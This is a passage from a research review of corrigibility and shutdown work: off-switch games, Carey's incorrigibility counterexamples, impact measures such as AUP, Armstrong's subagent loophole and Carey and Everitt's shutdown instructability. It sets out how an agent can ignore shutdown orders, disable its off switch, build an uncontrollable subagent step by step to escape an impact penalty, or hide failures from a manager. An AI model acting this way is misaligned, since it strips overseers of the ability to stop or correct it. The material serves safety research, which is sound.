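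The robot may also learn from sources other than the human's decision. If the human has a 10% chance of error, deferring has an expected value of 5. If the robot can disable its switch and judge from the human's old hotel reviews with a 5% chance of error, the expected value rises to 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that their model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information.

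Designers could keep the robot permanently unsure, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) defended this disobedience in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. They studied a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the human's preferences from them, and proved that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot served the human better than a blindly obedient one, and became less obedient over time until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. They pointed out that a self-driving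 car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not give up control when a child turns on manual mode by accident.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this behaviour is a feature or a bug. The example shows that a robot can meet the criterion, with every belief correct, and still go ahead after its owner has told it to stop. That makes it a counterexample for anyone who wants the definition to ensure that people can stop the robot. It does not show that assistance games produce harmful robots, because if the robot's probabilities are right, the human does better on average when the robot ignores a mistaken order.

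### Errors in the robot's model

Disobedience is much harder to defend when the robot's probabilities are wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows $\theta$ and gives orders, from which the robot tries to infer it. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$, either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human can convey about $\theta$ will make the robot choose the safe action. In 5% of all games the error coincides with $\theta = 1$ and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no game is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever orders they give. Adding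 a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot ignores that too.

A similar mistake in the hotel example would be to enter the bad case as +1 instead of −10. The robot would then expect 6.4 from booking and would attribute any refusal to human error. It would still be uncertain what the human wants, but it would be certain that it should go ahead.

Milli and colleagues had found a related problem. A robot whose model leaves out some features the human cares about obeys too little and can do worse than a blindly obedient one, while a robot whose model has irrelevant extra features obeys more than it needs to. They therefore suggested giving robots overly rich models and a trial period. The robot follows its first few orders, checks how often its own model agrees with them, and obeys from then on if the agreement is poor. Carey replied with the example of a robot that cannot tell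 a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It sees the human choose the action with that label every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and carries out the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would pass the trial and then ignore shutdown commands indefinitely.

Carey also tried hard-coding the robot to shut down on command. The human could then order the safe action first and shut down any robot that disobeyed, which raised the human's average result to 0.9. But a faulty robot avoided the situations in which the command worked whenever it could. Rewarding the robot for shutting down, as in utility indifference, helped only if the robot lost something by avoiding the button. If the button's parts were even slightly useful for something else, the robot avoided the button.

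In reply to the theorems, Carey grants that they hold for a system whose prior (its starting probabilities) and reward function contain no errors. But a shutdown button is there for the systems that do contain errors. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that someone could verify separately and that the agent had some incentive to keep, even if the rest of its program was wrong, and thought that such a system could probably be described within CIRL. (*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) pursues an alternative to relying on uncertainty about preferences.)

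### When the robot knows something the human does not

The original proof also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept the human perfectly rational. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

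| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always defers, the human cannot tell which code it has. The human therefore refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and defers only when it has modern code, which the human then allows only on version 2.0. This averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most they can achieve, so the robot bypasses a rational human half the time for the human's benefit.

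Giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always defers if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best robot defers for one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Letting the robot send a limited number of messages can also reduce deference. But if it can report everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the payoff.

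These robots do what is best by the payoffs in the table, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, and that avoiding shutdown to maximize it is then worrying. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their result does not contradict the original theorem, which assumes that the robot has no private information. But it shows that the guarantee fails where people would most want it, when an AI has more sensors and computes faster than its overseers.

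### Assumptions about learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their proof to a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that this theorem requires the robot to maximize expected utility and to be certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A robot that gives extra weight to worst cases may refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced robot would probably realize that its own updating might go wrong. If it gives any probability to that, it does better in some situations to turn free information down.

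These objections describe robots to which the theorem does not apply, but they do not show that such robots would resist shutdown in any particular case.

Neth's other objection, that even an ideal reasoner might mishear the human, matters more in practice. In one of Neth's examples, the value of a hotel booking is spread evenly between −10 and 90, so booking outright is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5. If the robot mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, with probability $m$, deferring is worth $40.5 - 41m$, so booking outright is better once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. The theorem guarantees that deferring to a rational human whom the robot hears perfectly is never worse than acting, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum advantage, so even a small error rate can outweigh the benefit of deferring.

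A penalty for communication has a similar effect. Benavoli and colleagues show that with any such penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never defers, even to a rational human. In the original example, by contrast, the robot would still defer if asking reduced its payoff by up to 4. Designers can therefore protect deference to some extent by keeping the penalty small and making deference reliable, at least while the robot still has much to learn.

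### A robot that decodes its human

Carey and Everitt's Example 26 combines a wrong model with manipulation. A human wants shutdown (0), task 1 or task 2, each with probability 1/3. The robot first decides whether to manipulate the human, then hears a report of what the human wants, and then acts. Without manipulation, the report is accurate. Manipulation shifts it by one place, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 0. According to the text, manipulation has no effect in a second model of the human, but the policy given as optimal makes sense only if manipulation shifts the report by two places in that model.

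A robot that knows how manipulation distorts the report can undo the distortion and do what the human wants. Payoffs of 1 for the right task, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for shutting down reproduce the figures that Carey and Everitt give. Honesty and obedience yield 2/3 under either model. Manipulating and decoding correctly yields slightly more than 2/3, presumably because the manipulation has some small benefit of its own. If the robot assumes a shift of one and the real shift is two, this happens:

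| What the human wants | What the human reports | What the robot infers and does | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown (0) | 2 | Task 1 | −1 |
| Task 1 | 0 | Task 2 | −1 |
| Task 2 | 1 | Shuts down | 0 |

The average is −2/3 even if the human was in fact immune to manipulation, so shutting down at once would have been better.

Carey and Everitt write that the robot will manipulate the human according to whichever model it considers more likely. With these payoffs, the robot would need to be much more confident than that, because a wrong guess loses 4/3 and a right one gains only the small benefit. If the benefit were 0.01, manipulation would raise expected utility only if the robot were more than 99% confident. The robot in the example is therefore overconfident, and a well-calibrated one would rarely do such harm. The example still reveals a weakness in the criterion, because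 a robot that maximizes expected human utility will give up an honest policy, which works under both models, for a trivial expected gain.

### What would count as a repair?

Carey's sign error and Example 26 refute the criterion if it requires only that the robot aim to satisfy human preferences, be uncertain about them and learn from human behaviour, because both cases meet these conditions and still fail. A defender can add that the robot's prior and its model of the human must be correct, which excludes both counterexamples and keeps the theorem. If the immaturity reading is right, definitions should improve through repairs like this.

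Checking that a prior is correct, however, requires knowing which preferences people might have and how their mistakes relate to those preferences, so the repaired criterion is at least partly value-laden. Carey and Everitt's own positive result for CIRL shows that the repair may require a lot. They prove that the robot shuts down whenever it should, assuming that it can work out the human's values from what it observes, knows what the human has seen, and controls its own shutdown, and that the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily.

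A correct model does not ensure that the robot will let the human switch it off, either. The robot that booked the hotel had no false beliefs. Garber's robot had none either, and its human was rational. Under the given payoffs, both robots served the human's interests by taking a decision away from the human. A better prior will not change that, because human control has value in an assistance game only insofar as it improves the outcome. Anyone who wants the robot to stop when told, even when it has good reason to think the order is a mistake, needs a criterion that explicitly requires this.

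## Why did successive impact measures meet new counterexamples?

An assistance game protects people only if the robot's model of their preferences is roughly right. Researchers who work on impact measures assume instead that the agent's goal is probably wrong somewhere, and try to limit the damage the agent does while pursuing it. An impact measure is a penalty on how much an agent changes the world or its own power to affect it. Impact measures, like utility indifference, were appealing partly because designers seemed able to apply them without knowing what humans value.

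The usual example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. If its reward depends only on getting across quickly, it breaks the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then need another for every other object in the room. A general penalty on disruption would cover them all.

### States, goals and penalties

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two parts. The baseline is a state of the world to compare with, and the deviation measure is a number for how far the actual state is from it. At each step the agent receives

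$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs, whereas the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not.

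One simple deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can. The unreachability penalty is then $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. It hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, instead averages the loss of reachability over all states:

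$$\text{RR}(x, b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\{0,\; R(b; y) - R(x; y)\}$$

Here $x$ is the actual state, $b$ is the baseline state, $N$ is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state $y$.

Suppose a room has two vases and its states differ only in which vases are intact. There are four possible states, and an agent that has broken nothing can still reach all of them. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. Unreachability would give a penalty of 1 in either case. The formula treats every state as equally worth reaching, but Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could use human feedback to weight the states people care about.

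Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

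$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The reasoning is that a smashed machine or a floor covered in paint gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers meant to specify. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals should therefore remain useful once somebody corrects its reward. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small gridworlds (simulated rooms made of squares).

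### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, even though they could have reached their own goal just as quickly without interfering.

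The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent incurs a penalty at every step the vase stays whole. After collecting its reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

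Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the actual state with the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing in the last step. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. This removed the incentive to offset and still gave the agent no reason to interfere with the sushi, but it no longer penalized delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase breaks only later, and by then the baseline already includes the moving vase. Both teams therefore added rollouts, which simulate several further steps of inaction from the actual state and from the baseline state and compare the results.

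Designers also had to decide whether to penalize gains in ability. Relative reachability counts only losses, so an agent can become better able to do the right thing without penalty, but it can also avoid shutdown and so remain able to do far more than an agent that is off. AUP penalizes that gain too, because it takes the absolute value of the change. However, the penalty is far too small if the comparison covers only the next step. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. The agent can attain 250 by disabling its off switch now and staying on forever, or 249 if it waits a step before disabling the switch. The unscaled penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1. The penalty would be close to 250 if the comparison were with a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing and the operators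 shut it down.

Turner and colleagues ran the variants through five gridworld tests:

| Version | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids a pacing human | Leaves the off switch alone | Does not undo its own task | Does not interfere with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
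| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP without rollouts | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Full AUP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

We would expect this kind of progress if the definitions are only young, since the last version handles every case that defeated an earlier one. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests as well if it used the same baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The improvement therefore came mostly from those two choices, and less from replacing states with goals.

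### What the stepwise baseline gave up

Some offsetting is useful. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. The older inaction baseline would have given the agent a reason to close the door.

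Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that the agent should close the door, because opening it was only a means to the task, but should leave the vase on the conveyor belt unbroken, because saving it was the task. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both effects, and the other baseline encourages it to undo neither. Krakovna and others proposed in 2020 to return to the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent while its task stays done, so that it would not put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough for this may also outweigh harmful side effects, and that many tasks have no clear point of completion. Worse, an agent that is still rewarded after finishing has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. They suggest protecting only the goal's causal consequences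 from being undone, which would need a causal model of the task and, so far, a task with a definite goal state.

Both baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. The agent is then not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it too. Lindner and colleagues point out a related weakness in rollouts, where an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing because the simulation forbids any further action. A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but somebody has to specify that for each task, which requires some idea of what safe behaviour is.

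### The agent that builds a helper and stops

In 2020 Armstrong published a different kind of counterexample in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot lives in a gridworld with a blue button and a red one. It earns its reward the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The impact penalty applies to any change in the robot's ability to achieve one auxiliary goal, which is to get some robot onto the red button as soon as possible. Closeness to the red button stands in for dangerous power. The robot can assemble a second robot, a subagent, from three parts beside it.

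Suppose that the red button is eight moves away and that the discount factor is 0.9. The agent's attainable utility for the red button is then $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. If it walks up to the square next to the button, this rises to 0.9, and under the stepwise baseline the agent will have paid 0.47 in penalties on the way (before any weighting). It can avoid paying as follows:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. The agent is still eight moves from the red button, exactly as it would be if it had done nothing, so the penalty is zero.
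2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to do whatever the agent would like.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. If the agent now set off for the red button, its two-turn head start would get it there first, so its attainable utility is still 0.43 and the penalty is still zero.
4. From then on the agent does nothing. The stepwise baseline compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

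The subagent can now press the blue button, earn the agent's reward and gather any amount of power on the way.

Rollouts partly close this gap. If the simulation assumes that the agent follows some policy other than inaction, the agent can program the subagent to behave well only while the agent follows that policy, and then deviate from it. This trick fails if the simulation assumes inaction, because an idle agent is following the simulated policy. But Armstrong argues that the stepwise baseline then works like the inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists, and the inaction baseline has its own gap.

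With an inaction baseline and a penalty on gains, an agent working alone has to take a long detour to the blue button to avoid coming within eight squares of the red one. A subagent can walk straight past the red button. The penalty depends on how quickly *the agent* could get some robot onto that button, and the agent is still eight moves away and cannot redirect the subagent. The subagent must still stay off the red button, since its approach would otherwise raise the utility the agent could expect by waiting. Using a subagent therefore makes the restriction much weaker, since the agent only has to avoid doing something rather than lack the power to do it.

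The escape works only if the agent cannot control its subagent. If the agent could shout "go south" and be obeyed, the subagent's position would count as part of the agent's own power. This result is worse than the one for utility indifference, because the penalty gives the agent a reason to build machinery it cannot control, whereas under utility indifference it only lacked a reason to build obedient machinery.

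Armstrong's general diagnosis, which does not depend on subagents, is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. A robot that disables its ability to turn can walk right past the red button without penalty, because it could no longer step onto the button. Subagents are an especially flexible way to reduce the penalty like this.

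Subagents do less to undermine penalties on losses. Suppose there is only one pair of legs and the agent gives it to the subagent. The agent can no longer reach the red button, so its attainable utility falls from 0.43 to 0 and it is penalized for the difference. It can avoid the penalty if the subagent will carry it to the button on command, but then it hasn't lost the ability to get there. Armstrong concludes that, with an inaction baseline, subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker. Relative reachability, which is meant to keep states reachable, still mostly works, while AUP, which also penalizes gains in order to limit the agent's power, mostly fails to limit it.

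Yet under the version that withstands the subagent, which uses an inaction baseline and penalizes only losses, the agent disabled the off switch and put the vase back on the belt (second row of the table). Krakovna and colleagues found that removing the discount on reachability stopped the agent from putting the vase back, but it still disabled the switch. Nobody in this exchange produced a measure that handled both the old counterexamples and the new one.

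The gridworld has only one auxiliary goal, and Armstrong grants that a large set of goals would constrain the subagent much more. The agent would have to keep its ability to pursue each one roughly unchanged. But a capable agent has many more actions available than a robot in a gridworld, and using a subagent only has to incur a smaller penalty than doing the job directly.

One repair would be to count the subagent's abilities as the agent's own, but then the formula would have to identify subagents. Armstrong asks what should happen if the agent sends a boulder rolling past the red button. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning just as the program keeps the subagent from turning, and it is hard to say why only the subagent "could have" gone south. A commenter proposed dropping the comparison with inaction and penalizing the ability itself, but pointed out that the agent would then have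 a reason to stop *humans* from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. The commenter thought a robust measure would have to distinguish people from subagents and use particular facts about its environment. Turner disagreed, saying that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already scaled to complex environments.

### The 2019 exchange on pessimism

The year before, researchers had argued about the more basic question of whether impact measures would lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment. Oliver Habryka doubted that they would, though he had recommended a grant for Turner, and Turner asked other researchers for their *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*.

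Daniel Filan's answer was that almost any use of AI has an enormous impact if impact is measured physically. A computer doing anything important gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually changes the weather. Waiting for programs to finish also changes when people leave the office, and so which partners they meet and which children they have. To give harmless uses a low score, the measure has to describe the world much as people do when they judge outcomes. Filan suspected that getting such a description would take as much human input as teaching the AI human values directly, which would make the impact measure unnecessary. Filan called this an impression and could not rule out that a good method exists.

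Krakovna, who had proposed a measure herself, ranked similar concerns first and second. Random auxiliary goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Designers could limit what the agent perceives, but it might then miss things that matter to people and are also hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas. Butterfly effects are another problem, because counting them would leave no action with a low impact, while ignoring them may let the agent cause them on purpose. Krakovna thought a useful measure might have to depend on some human values, but would still be worth having if it were easier to design than a full account of them. One existing method infers what people care about from the state of the world when the agent arrives. For example, if a busy room contains intact vases, people must have been walking around them.

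Turner replied that AUP scores how well the agent could pursue various goals, not the state of the world. Some things, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, help with nearly any goal, so the penalty should track power even when the auxiliary goals are meaningless to people. This answers part of the objection, but the discussion that followed found another way in which the penalty depends on human values. If the agent's description of the world distinguishes blue vases from green ones, a random goal may depend on the colour, and the penalty changes. Krakovna concluded that both measures are independent of the description only if they use the coarsest description that preserves every difference that matters to the true reward, and a designer cannot identify that description without some knowledge of what people want.

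The size of an impact also doesn't show whether it is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. Suppose one reaction yields 10 kg of toxic waste and another, equally productive, yields 50 kg of oxygen. The agent chooses the toxic reaction whatever the weight of the penalty, unless the weight is so high that the agent shuts down the plant. AUP could avoid this with auxiliary goals that reflect which effects people dislike, but the designer would then have to specify those goals correctly.

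Wei Dai and Rohin Shah were more concerned with usefulness. Dai understood AUP as meant only to prevent catastrophic side effects, since ordinary ones are too complicated to capture. He thought an AI safe only in that sense would be unsuitable for everyday jobs such as inventing a better widget, and that people would have to save it for reducing existential risks, where lesser damage might be acceptable. Shah thought it hard for any measure to be independent of human values and prevent every catastrophe while leaving the AI able to do useful things. Impact measures were meant to achieve the first two, and he expected a strong trade-off with the third. In *four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, Turner accepted for the time being that low-impact general AI could not do "really ambitious stuff", but by then he was more interested in the mathematics, which seemed a promising way to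 define power and prove when agents with different goals would seek it.

Paul Christiano's objection, which Turner quoted in the question *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, would apply even to a perfect measure. Christiano wanted AI to help people negotiate agreements, improve institutions and cope with a fast-changing world, which would have a very large impact if it worked. In the failure Christiano considered most likely, people gradually lose control of events over months or years, and no single action need have a noticeably greater impact than what they had asked for. If that is right, low impact is the wrong requirement for many of the systems people want, and a better baseline would not help.

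The forum user Vaniver doubted that impact measures could be solved separately from the rest of alignment, but still found the attempts useful. Relative reachability showed Vaniver how much a description of the world must already reflect human values before a statistical measure over states means anything. It also gave Vaniver the idea of a different way to teach an AI, by asking people how different two situations are instead of which is better. This is evidence that people learned something general from the failures, as the immaturity reading requires, although what Vaniver learned about descriptions also supports the view that adequate definitions are value-laden.

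### SafeLife

Krakovna had ended by proposing to test impact measures outside gridworlds, as the best way to find out whether these worries were decisive. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a suitable set of tests, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, while fragile green patterns nearby correspond to the vase.

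Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced by compressing what the agent saw into one number. They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
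| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

With a cruder penalty on every change from the starting state, the agent did less damage than with AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward, and in the last task it usually earned none. These results are mixed, but they count against the view that a general penalty must make an agent less useful.

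The experimental results bear less on the objections from 2019 and 2020. The agent saw a grid of coloured cells, so the designers had chosen a description of the world that left out air molecules. The score measured disturbed green cells, and the experiment did not test whether a more capable agent would escape the penalty by building another agent. Turner and colleagues also found that the agent stopped moving when they raised the penalty's weight far enough. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers the weight step by step until the agent does something useful may go directly from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe.

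### Where the work went

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), placed AUP within a broader study of why agents seek power. Several later papers use parts of the older measures in other methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only effects that the agent estimates to be negative. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as a forerunner of work on risky use of software tools. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a similar baseline to judge how badly an agent performs.

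*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives: deferring to humans, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, a form of AUP, and the task itself. The AUP term does not have to restrain subagents, because a separate rule requires every subagent to inherit all five objectives. The formal model has an explicit action for creating a subagent, so it is always clear when the rule applies. A real system would still need some way to recognize that action in cases like Armstrong's, where a robot assembled its subagent from parts lying on the floor.

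Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep AUP's formula but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. They also adjust the weight of the penalty according to how often something goes wrong. Unlike AUP, their method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, provided that somebody can recognize those outcomes and that the default action is safe. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on language-model agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. With the penalty, the share of favours designed as traps that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of requests the agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. This is a modest case of the trade-off Shah expected, and the experimenters had specified the penalized harm in advance.

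## Did the counterexamples lead to better definitions of human control?

A definition that Carey and Everitt published in 2023 is the best evidence that the counterexamples led to better ones. Utility indifference, the off-switch game and the impact measures each started with a way to build an agent, and the counterexamples came afterwards. Carey and Everitt first asked what has to be true of an agent and its overseer for shutdown to protect the overseer, and then worked out when the older proposals would produce such an agent.

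Their model is a chain of five events. The agent makes a first decision, the human makes a request $H$, the agent decides how to respond, the agent either shuts down or doesn't ($S$), and the human receives utility $U$. $H=0$ means the human requests shutdown, and $S=0$ means the agent and all its subagents have shut down. The response and the shutdown are separate events because an agent may try to obey but fail because it earlier built machinery that does not respond to its commands.

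### Three conditions

The first condition is obedience. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy,

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$$

Under $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$, the human asks for shutdown whether or not they really would, so an agent can't pass by making sure that nobody ever asks.

Obedience is little use if the human doesn't know when to ask, so the agent must also ensure vigilance. Let $i$ be the human's information at the time, and $U_{S=0}$ the utility the human would get if the agent shut down. A vigilant human satisfies

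$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; H = 0$$

In words, the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it, given the available information. The condition still holds if the human asks more often than necessary.

An agent could still escape by making itself indispensable, since a vigilant human won't stop an agent whose absence would be a disaster. Caution closes this loophole by requiring that shutdown leave the human no worse off than a neutral level of 0:

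$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse. Its work is worth 10 to the manager if it goes well, which has probability 0.6, and −20 if it goes badly. Shutting the agent down is worth 0, or −30 if it has deleted the only stock records.

| | Work goes well | Work goes badly | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 10 | Manager stops the agent: 0 | 6 |
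| No obedience | 10 | Agent ignores the request: −20 | −2 |
| No vigilance | 10 | Manager never asks: −20 | −2 |
| No caution | 10 | Stopping would cost 30, so the manager rightly doesn't ask: −20 | −2 |

Carey and Everitt call an agent that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable. A weaker version replaces obedience with a condition that the agent never actually ignores a request, so it doesn't restrict how the agent would respond to a request the human never makes.

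### What the conditions guarantee

A shutdown-instructable agent never gives the human negative expected utility. Carey's thesis sets out the proof in full. Let $A$ contain every state of information in which carrying on would be worse than shutting down. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[U] &= \sum_{i \in A} P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid i] + \sum_{i \notin A} P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid i] \\
&\ge \sum_{i \in A} P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid i] + \sum_{i \notin A} P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \\
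&= \sum_{i \in A} P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid i] + \sum_{i \notin A} P(i)\,\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \\
&= \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because outside $A$ carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The third follows from vigilance and obedience, because inside $A$ the human asks the agent to stop and it does, so the human gets exactly the shutdown utility. The final inequality follows from caution.

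This definition excludes the earlier counterexamples. An agent with disobedient construction machinery violates obedience, because shutdown covers subagents. The manipulative agent of Example 25 violates vigilance, and the robot that decodes its human in Example 26 violates obedience. The definition also concerns only behaviour and its consequences, so it applies to systems that don't maximize a utility function, and testers don't need access to an agent's internals. However, it describes an agent and a human together, so the same agent could be instructable by an attentive manager but not by a distracted one.

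In a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), Carey argued that corrigibility is not quite what a safety guarantee needs, and that researchers should aim for shutdown instructability instead. The two differ most over manipulation, which the 2015 description of corrigibility forbids outright. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their agent might cure cancer but also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, since a vigilant human would still prefer to keep it running. They think a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by deceiving people or withholding information, but their formula seems to allow some of this. Suppose the warehouse work goes well 80% of the time and the agent hides every failure. Given what the manager knows, the expected value of letting the agent continue is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so a vigilant manager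 need not ask it to shut down. The agent meets all three conditions, yet the manager gets 4 instead of the 8 they would have got with honest reports.

An agent that always switches itself off at once also meets the definition, as long as switching off does no harm. The theorem guarantees only that people will do no worse than the neutral level, so the designer still has to make the agent useful.

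### If the human had wanted something else

In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot's user is equally likely to want to talk or to stop. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to a user who wants to talk and −1 to a user who wants to stop, while shutting down is worth 0 to both. The chatbot can manipulate the user into asking for the opposite of what they want. If it then obeys, the average value to the user is −1/2. If it instead does the opposite of what they ask, the two reversals cancel out and the average is 1/2, the same as with an honest, obedient chatbot.

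The chatbot that reverses everything is disobedient, but it does shut down whenever it should. Carey and Everitt call this property shutdown alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid i] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid i) = 1$$

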